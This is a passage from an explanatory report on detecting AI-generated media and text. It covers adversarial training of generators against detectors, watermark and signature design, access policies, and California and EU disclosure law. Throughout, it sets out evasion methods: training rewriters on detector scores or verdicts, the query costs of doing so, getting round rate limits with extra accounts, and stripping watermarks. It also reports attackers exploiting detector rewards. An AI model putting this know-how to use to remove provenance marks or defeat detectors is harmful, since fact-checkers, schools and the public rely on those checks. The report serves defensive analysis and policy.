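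Most of the benefit came from the first round of generator training and detector retraining, which raised balanced accuracy by 14.6 points across seven test collections. Two further rounds added 1.3 and 0.7 points. Cao and colleagues think that later rounds mostly revisited the same kinds of image, so they recommend a single round, whereas a GAN trains its generator and discriminator against each other continuously.

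Repetition helped more in *SPARED* (Bao, Guo and colleagues, 2026). The attacker model edits real photographs according to an instruction, and the detector is a vision-language model that explains its reasoning before giving a verdict. The attacker receives a reward of 1 if the detector misjudges either the original or the edited photograph and a separate model confirms that the edit follows the instruction. The detector then trains on these pairs. Since both photographs in a pair show the same scene, the detector cannot tell them apart by subject or image format and has to find traces of the edit.

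Over three rounds of detector training, accuracy on the DeepfakeJudge-Detect benchmark rose from 69.6 percent to 72.1, 76.0 and then 79.5 percent. Continued training on the first round's images reached only 74.3 percent, even with far more computation. Training on new photographs edited by an attacker that never learned reached 73.7 percent. An attacker that adapts to the detector therefore seems to matter more than additional data. In the last round, however, accuracy on images from one generator, Janus, fell from 86.5 to 73.1 percent, even though the average over ten generators rose.

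Bao and colleagues also removed the check on instructions and rewarded the attacker only for fooling the detector. The attacker fooled it slightly more often, but it followed instructions less often and its typical edit shrank by 27 percent, leaving the photographs closer to the originals. Training on these images lowered the detector's accuracy to 66.7 percent. It caught 95.1 percent of fakes but recognised only 38.2 percent of real photographs, probably because the barely edited fakes had trained it to classify anything that looked real as fake.

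The training method therefore does not determine whether an attack alters a fake or improves the generator. An attacker trained on a detector's score can still learn changes that don't make the output more realistic. Bao and colleagues prevented this with a separate check on the edit, Cao and colleagues with a penalty on drift, and Ye and colleagues partly with a reward for matching the prompt.

*The Image as Its Own Reward* (2025) describes another safeguard, which is to retrain the reward model while the generator learns. The reward model compares generated images with high-quality reference images, much like a GAN's discriminator. If the generated images start to score higher on average than the reference ones, the researchers treat this as a sign of possible reward exploitation.

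### An early precedent in speech

Speech researchers had used a detector to train speech synthesisers years earlier. Synthetic voices at the time often sounded muffled. A synthesiser trained only to minimise its average error against recordings tends to blend the many ways a person could say a sentence, and the blend is smoother than any real recording.

Saito, Takamichi and Saruwatari (2017) addressed this problem in *Training algorithm to deceive anti-spoofing verification for DNN-based speech synthesis*. They added the judgement of an anti-spoofing system to the synthesiser's training loss, which in simplified form is

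L = L_error + w · L_spoof

The first term measures how far the synthetic speech is from a real recording of the same sentence. The second is large when the anti-spoofing system recognises the speech as synthetic, and w sets the weight of this second term. *The Attacker's Perspective on Automatic Speaker Verification* reports that the method improved the quality of the speech and also deceived the anti-spoofing system. The first term helps to explain both results, because it kept the output close to a real recording and so limited how far the synthesiser could use strange noises to fool the detector.

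The same researchers then extended the method to a GAN, which made synthetic speech pass as genuine more often. Later speech generators also trained against detectors, but not the public one. HiFi-GAN (Kong, Kim and Bae, 2020), for example, trains alongside its own discriminators, which learn to separate its output from real recordings. Training a discriminator requires only recordings and a generator, and HiFi-GAN's developers already had both.

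An outside anti-spoofing system is more useful to someone who wants to get past that system. *Spoofing Speaker Verification Systems with Deep Multi-speaker Text-to-speech Synthesis* (2019) found that anti-spoofing systems were vulnerable if attackers knew the structure of the model. Some are now easy to obtain. The free toolkit *DetectZoo* (Ebrahimi, Jamali and colleagues, 2026) includes the speech detectors RawNet2 and AASIST, which check the raw sound wave for tiny irregularities, and returns a numerical score for each recording.

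### Blinking and heartbeats

Some detection cues stop working even when nobody trains a generator on a detector's score. In *In Ictu Oculi*, Li, Chang and Lyu (2018) noticed that people in early deepfake videos seldom blinked, probably because the generators had learned from photographs, few of which show people with their eyes closed. The researchers trained a neural network to follow the eyes from frame to frame and judge whether they were open or shut.

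The cue did not last long. Lyu later recounted that within weeks of posting a draft of the paper, his team received anonymous messages with links to fake videos in which people blinked more normally. The senders may have read the paper, but they didn't need its classifier, because adding pictures of closed eyes to the training data, or training on video, would correct the fault directly. A description of the weakness was probably more useful to forgers than a score, since they could learn from it what their data lacked. This is one side of the "detection dilemma", in which publishing a method helps both forgers and the people trying to catch them.

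A better generator might also have learned to blink without detection research, because a model that learns to reproduce video accurately will reproduce the blinks in it. The timing of the messages suggests that publication sped up the change, but an anecdote cannot show how soon it would have happened anyway.

The history of pulse signals is clearer evidence of general improvement. A person's skin changes colour slightly with each heartbeat, and software can measure this in ordinary video. Several detectors relied on the assumption that deepfakes do not preserve this signal, but Seibold, Wisotzky and colleagues (2025) found a realistic pulse in recent face-swap videos in *High-quality deepfakes have a heart!* The pulse matched that of the person in the driving video, the original recording that supplies the movements and expressions.

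The generators had apparently copied the pulse by accident. A face-swapping model that closely reproduces small changes in the light and colour of the driving video also reproduces the pulse. This can happen even if nobody rewards the model for having a pulse or knows that pulse detectors exist, so keeping those detectors secret would not have kept the pulse useful for detecting fakes.

Seibold and colleagues suggest that detectors could instead examine how blood flow varies across different parts of the face, which a face swap may not copy correctly. A forger with access to such a detector could train a generator against it, but a generator that copies the driving video more precisely might reproduce these variations without that training.

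## Who gets access to detectors, and what release changes

The more people can use a detector, the easier it becomes for forgers to get around it. *The Deepfake Detection Dilemma* (Leibowicz, McGregor and Ovadya, 2021) calls this the detection dilemma, and the story of the blinking deepfakes is a small example of it. Anyone who builds a detector therefore has to decide who can use it and how much it reveals.

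### Reasons to share a detector anyway

Leibowicz and colleagues held three workshops with ten people from news organisations, technology companies and human rights work. Journalists and fact-checkers want detectors to test whether a video is real. Human rights groups often want a way to stop people from dismissing genuine evidence of abuse as fake. If only the largest technology companies have good detectors, all of these groups have to work without them. Too much secrecy also slows research, because fewer people work on detection and most defenders never get the latest methods.

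Leibowicz and colleagues recommend "goldilocks exposure", a middle course between full release and secrecy. A few trusted developers would share the strongest detectors. Civil society organisations would vet journalists and others for access to weaker versions with a limited number of queries, and would lose their own access if they vetted carelessly. Videos that could do serious harm would go on to the stronger detectors. Poorer countries may have few organisations that can do the vetting, so the plan could leave them with little access. Leibowicz and colleagues acknowledge that some people would still prefer that outcome over detectors that no longer work anywhere.

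A detector can also leak information even when nobody outside the platform can query it. If the platform removes a fake at once, the uploader learns that the detector caught it. Acting later against the whole account reveals less, and publishing only the total number of detected fakes doesn't reveal which ones were caught.

But a detector that is kept secret can still be inaccurate. In a competition that Facebook funded, the entry that did best on Facebook's own test fakes was about 83 percent accurate on them. It was only about 57 percent accurate on videos from real users, where it ranked 905th. The best entry on the users' videos was about 65 percent accurate. The detectors made these errors on unfamiliar videos that nobody had made to evade detection.

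### When publication helps defenders

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, examine when publishing research increases its misuse and when it helps prevent it. AI researchers often borrow an answer from computer security, where publishing a software flaw tends to help defenders. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that this works because of particular facts about software: attackers could often have found the flaw themselves, programmers can usually write a complete fix within weeks, and automatic updates deliver it.

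In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. The only fully effective remedy was to stop using master keys, which meant changing the locks building by building.

The owner of a hosted detector can update it for every user at once, but a downloaded copy may stay in use for years. An update is also a less complete fix than a software patch. Shevlane and Dafoe cite an experiment with Grover, a language model built in 2019 to write and detect fake news articles. When researchers used Grover's detector to filter out the articles it could recognise, the remaining ones were harder to detect unless the detector trained on many of them. Shevlane and Dafoe compare this retraining to a vaccine, and they count the result as a reason not to make a detection system freely available.

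Publishing a detector makes the most difference to people who can run published training code but lack the data to build a good detector themselves. A company like Meituan, which built its own image detectors, gains little from a public one. A student who wants to disguise an essay can't train a rewriter, but can use one if someone in the first group trains and releases it.

Shevlane and Dafoe reject the argument, sometimes used to defend a release, that someone else would soon publish the same thing. They suggest asking instead which rule the whole field should follow. But much of the field has already chosen to release its text detectors. Another public classifier of a familiar type would probably add little for someone training an attack generator, though a detector that uses a new kind of evidence could add much more.

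Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that, in a significant fraction of cases, publishing AI research harms security on balance. They consider only security, not other benefits of openness such as scientific progress. For detectors, one of those benefits is that outsiders can check how often they wrongly flag people.

### Grades of access

Leibowicz and colleagues distinguish five levels of access, from published weights to private use. The table also separates numeric scores from plain verdicts, because the difference affects training.

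| What outsiders get | What a would-be trainer gains | What an honest user gains |
|---|---|---|
| Trained weights | Unlimited free scores, plus the detector's internal features | Private checks, and the ability to test for errors |
| The design, without weights | Instructions for building a stand-in | The ability to examine the method or train a version for other material |
| Numeric scores | A ranking of almost any two outputs | A sense of how close the case is |
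| Verdicts only | A signal only when two outputs get different verdicts | A simple answer that hides borderline cases |
| Access for vetted users | Little, unless an account leaks | Full use for those who qualify, and nothing for others |
| No outside access | Whatever the owner's actions reveal | No checks of their own |

Detector scores alone were enough to train RealGen. Leibowicz and colleagues expected that publishing a detector's design without its weights would help only the best-resourced adversaries, who could collect the data and train their own copy. That now looks too optimistic, since two researchers, Tommasel and Rodriguez, built their stand-in for the detector mdok this way.

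Hiding the scores also deprives honest users of useful information. A teacher deciding whether to question a student needs to know whether the essay's score barely crossed the threshold or far exceeded it.

### Verdicts, rate limits and secrecy

A forger needs only a detector's verdicts to get a single fake past it. Leibowicz and colleagues calculate that a forger could beat a detector that is 99.9 percent accurate by submitting, on average, 1,000 slightly different versions of the same fake. This assumes that each version independently has a 0.1 percent chance of passing, which gives about a 63 percent chance of at least one success in 1,000 tries. Real attempts are not independent, so all 1,000 may fail if the detector relies on a feature that every version shares.

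Training a generator on verdicts is harder than training it on scores, but often still feasible. In preference training, a pair of outputs is useful only if the detector rates one above the other. If a share p of outputs passes, two outputs get different verdicts with probability 2p(1 − p). Originality caught 89 percent of the untrained model's stories in Nicks and colleagues' test, so p was 0.11 and about 20 percent of pairs would have been usable. A trainer would need about five times as many queries as with numeric scores. If only 1 percent of outputs pass, the trainer needs about 50 times as many.

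Nicks and colleagues put the cost of enough queries at under $150, so these multiples would raise it to under $800 and under $8,000. The increase is probably smaller, because a model learns little from pairs with nearly equal numeric scores anyway, and more outputs pass as training proceeds.

How well a rate limit works depends on how easily someone can open more accounts. At 100 checks a day per account, 10,000 queries would take 100 days with one account but one day with 100 accounts. Vetting users makes extra accounts harder to get and unusual use easier to notice. In one of Leibowicz and colleagues' scenarios, a government operative steals a journalist's login to test a disinformation campaign, and the detector's owner locks the account after a jump in traffic. A limit set to prevent training runs would not stop an operative who wanted to check only a few videos.

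Someone training an attack generator can avoid access limits by using a public detector, but the evidence is mixed on whether the resulting attacks also fool other detectors. Training against OpenAI's free RoBERTa detector made one commercial detector much less accurate but left others about as accurate as before. Keeping a detector secret therefore protects it mainly to the extent that it works differently from the public ones.

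### Why checking a signature teaches nobody to forge one

A digital signature shows who vouches for a file. The signer, such as a company that runs an image generator, keeps a private key and publishes a matching public key. Software reduces the file to a short string of digits called a hash, then uses the private key to compute a signature from the hash. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the file. Changing one pixel changes the hash, so the check fails.

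The most widely used system for media is Content Credentials, an open standard from the industry group C2PA. It attaches signed information to a file about its origin and editing history.

Signature checks are useless as a training reward. A nearly correct forgery fails just as a random guess does, so every attempt earns 0 and training has nothing to reinforce. An attacker model faces the same difficulty when its target refuses every request. Cryptographers design modern signature schemes so that forging a signature without the private key would take around 2^128 steps. At a billion billion steps a second, that is about ten trillion years. Publishing the checker does not shorten the search, although anyone who steals the private key can sign anything.

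A valid signature shows who made a statement about a file, but not whether the statement is true. A missing signature shows even less. According to OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026), files can lose this information through uploads, format changes or screenshots. Photographs from ordinary cameras have no signature, and neither do fakes from downloaded models that don't add one. OpenAI's public checking tool therefore reports no definite conclusion when it finds no mark. A content detector, by contrast, gives a score to any file, including one whose maker wants to hide its origin.

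### Watermarks

Watermarks fall between signatures and content detectors. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains the watermark in the company's Claude models, which is based on a method from Google DeepMind. When several next words would do equally well, such as "overcast" and "grey", a language model normally picks one at random. With the watermark, a secret key and the few preceding words determine the choice. Readers cannot see the difference, but someone with the key can check how well a text's words match the choices the key would produce. The evidence is stronger in longer texts and weak in passages such as computer code, where the model has little choice of words.

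Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports that OpenAI's text watermark detector catches about 80 percent of 200-token passages at a target false-positive rate of 1 percent. After someone changes a quarter of the words, it catches 17 percent.

A simplified model shows how the drop can be so steep. Suppose that each word agrees with the key 50 percent of the time in unmarked text and 61 percent of the time in marked text. A 200-word passage then has about 100 agreements if it is unmarked and 122 if it is marked. With a threshold of 117, the detector falsely flags about 1 percent of unmarked passages and catches about 79 percent of marked ones. Suppose someone then changes a quarter of the words at random. If this removed only a quarter of the excess agreements, the detector would still catch half of the marked passages. But if the mark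 on each word also depends on the two preceding words, it survives only when all three are unchanged, which happens about 42 percent of the time (0.75³). The marked passage then has about 109 agreements, and the detector catches only about 15 percent of such passages.

Like a signature, a watermark depends on a secret key and identifies only the provider that added it. Claude's detector cannot recognise text from another company's model, which would have a different key. But like a content detector, a watermark detector gives a probabilistic result, and small edits can change its score gradually, so the scores could guide training.

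The rewriter would learn to remove the mark, which it can do without writing more like a person. Someone could also reverse the reward and train a model to add a company's mark to text the company's model never wrote, perhaps to discredit a genuine document. The European Commission's *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content* (2026), a study by an independent expert, includes the difficulty of learning and forging a mark among its criteria.

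A provider can publish the key that checks a signature without letting anyone else sign, but a text watermark like Claude's uses the same key to add and read the mark. Anyone who had that key could forge marks, or test edits without limit until the mark disappeared. Providers therefore have good reason to keep the key on their own servers and check text there on request.

### Tools that remove the signs

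People have already built several tools that they say remove watermarks. EBU, the association of European public broadcasters, warns that internet users have made some for stripping Google's SynthID watermark. CREATe, a university research centre, describes one for removing Claude's text watermark. Its developer says he did not build it to enable fraud. Anthropic accepts that rewriting every word would remove its watermark, but adds that such a text may no longer count as AI-generated.

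Tools that disguise machine text from content detectors have to remove signs that nobody put there on purpose. Rivera Soto and colleagues found that these tools often leave new signs behind. A detector's developer can exploit this by running known machine text through a commercial tool, which produces correctly labelled training examples for little more than the price of a subscription.

The experiments with Grover, the rewriter MASH and the 2025 Voight-Kampff winner suggest that such retraining works against the method it targets. But in the last two, the retrained detectors did worse on ordinary text, so a company might hesitate to retrain often. The maker of a rewriting tool can also respond to an update, since it can buy access to the detector just as easily.

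### What companies have released

In 2025, Google announced *SynthID Detector*, a portal open at first only to early testers, with a waiting list for journalists, media professionals and researchers. It highlights which parts of a file are likely to carry the watermark. That helps a journalist examine a partly edited picture, but it would also show a forger which parts of the mark remain.

Google's *SynthID Detector onboarding form* limited applications for the most comprehensive version of the detector to active journalists and verification professionals with a work email address. Google also placed a further condition on their accounts, citing security. Everyone else could use simpler checks in the Gemini app. SecurityBrief reports that people have used these checks 50 million times.

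Google is opening the portal to everyone after testing it with journalists, according to Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID*. The portal also recognises watermarked media from partners, including OpenAI. The 2025 version accepted text, but Google DeepMind mentions only images, video and audio when describing the public version.

OpenAI hesitated for longer over text. BTW Media's *OpenAI’s text watermarking method for detecting AI-generated text* reports that the company was cautious because people might circumvent a text watermark and because it might affect people who do not write in English. OpenAI changed course in October 2026. Its *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026) gives European law as the reason and calls text watermarking an early technology "with significant limitations". OpenAI is adding the watermark to eligible ChatGPT and Codex text in the EU, and Sharma (2026),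 in *ChatGPT users, your AI-written text will soon carry a hidden watermark*, expected this to take a few weeks. Researchers get access to the text detector first, but anyone can use OpenAI's checking tool for images and audio, and developers can connect their own software to it.

Anthropic divides access similarly, according to its *How Claude marks AI-generated content*. Anyone can check for free whether a file carries Claude's signature. The text watermark detector is open only to approved organisations, such as regulators, fact-checkers, researchers and schools, and to some business customers. Anthropic plans to widen access over time.

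This division fits the difference between signatures and watermarks. Besides the risk of evasion, another reason to restrict a text detector is that its results can mislead people. At a false-positive rate of 1 percent, a university that checked 5,000 essays written without AI would falsely flag about 50. Even a correct result can mislead, because Claude may have translated or edited a text that a person wrote. Approved users can make these mistakes too, but a company can at least explain the detector's limits to them before they start.

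### What the law requires

California's AI Transparency Act took effect on August 2, 2026, after a seven-month delay. It originally covered generative AI systems with more than a million monthly users. An amendment, SB 1000, became law on September 30 and removed that threshold, according to CalMatters (2026). With a few exceptions, any company that offers the public in California an image, video or audio generator must now provide a free detection tool. The law does not require one for text.

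SB 1000 also renamed the "AI detection tool" a "disclosure verification tool", which describes it better. The tool must let a user assess whether the company's own system created or altered a file. It must also show any information it finds in the file about the file's authenticity or the system that produced it, but not personal information unless the person concerned has agreed. The law does not require the tool to score how machine-made the file looks.

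The company must also place a hidden disclosure in the files its system produces, as far as technically feasible. The disclosure gives the company's name, the system's version, the time of creation and a unique identifier, and states whether the system created or altered the content. The law requires the disclosure to be permanent or "extraordinarily difficult to remove or tamper with". The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation.

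Other software must be able to use the tool automatically. This lets a newsroom check thousands of files, but it would also help someone train a model to remove the marks. The law allows reasonable limits on access to prevent malicious use or where there are demonstrable risks to the system's security. A cap on queries would probably qualify. Restricting the tool to approved journalists, as Google first did, looks harder to justify because the law requires the tool to be publicly accessible.

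The European Union's rules also cover text. Article 50 of its AI Act requires providers to mark AI-generated content in a form that machines can detect. The requirement took effect on August 2, 2026, and Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) reports that older models had until December 2 to comply. Violations can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026).

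A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply. *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (European Commission, 2026) announced the final version in June, and Anthropic counts about 190 signatories. Providers that sign must offer a way to detect content from their own systems. According to the law firm Freshfields, this detection must in principle be free, though some providers with fewer than a million monthly users and high running costs are exempt. Another firm, PLMJ, adds that providers must present the results clearly and accessibly.

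The California State Senate's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* reports that the experts who led work on this part of the European code said its rules align with California's, but the two seem to differ on access. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, the code requires detection tools for "relevant stakeholders", such as users and researchers. Anthropic considers its list of approved organisations consistent with its commitments. A company can therefore restrict access to its text detector in Europe while still having to keep its image checker open in California.

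Slaughter and May report that the code does not require signatories to offer forensic tools, which look for AI content after someone has removed its marks, because the code's drafters consider these tools too immature to meet the Act's quality requirements. California's law likewise requires detection only of content from the company's own system. Both laws therefore let developers decide whether to publish a general content detector, the kind researchers have used to train evasive text generators and more realistic image models.
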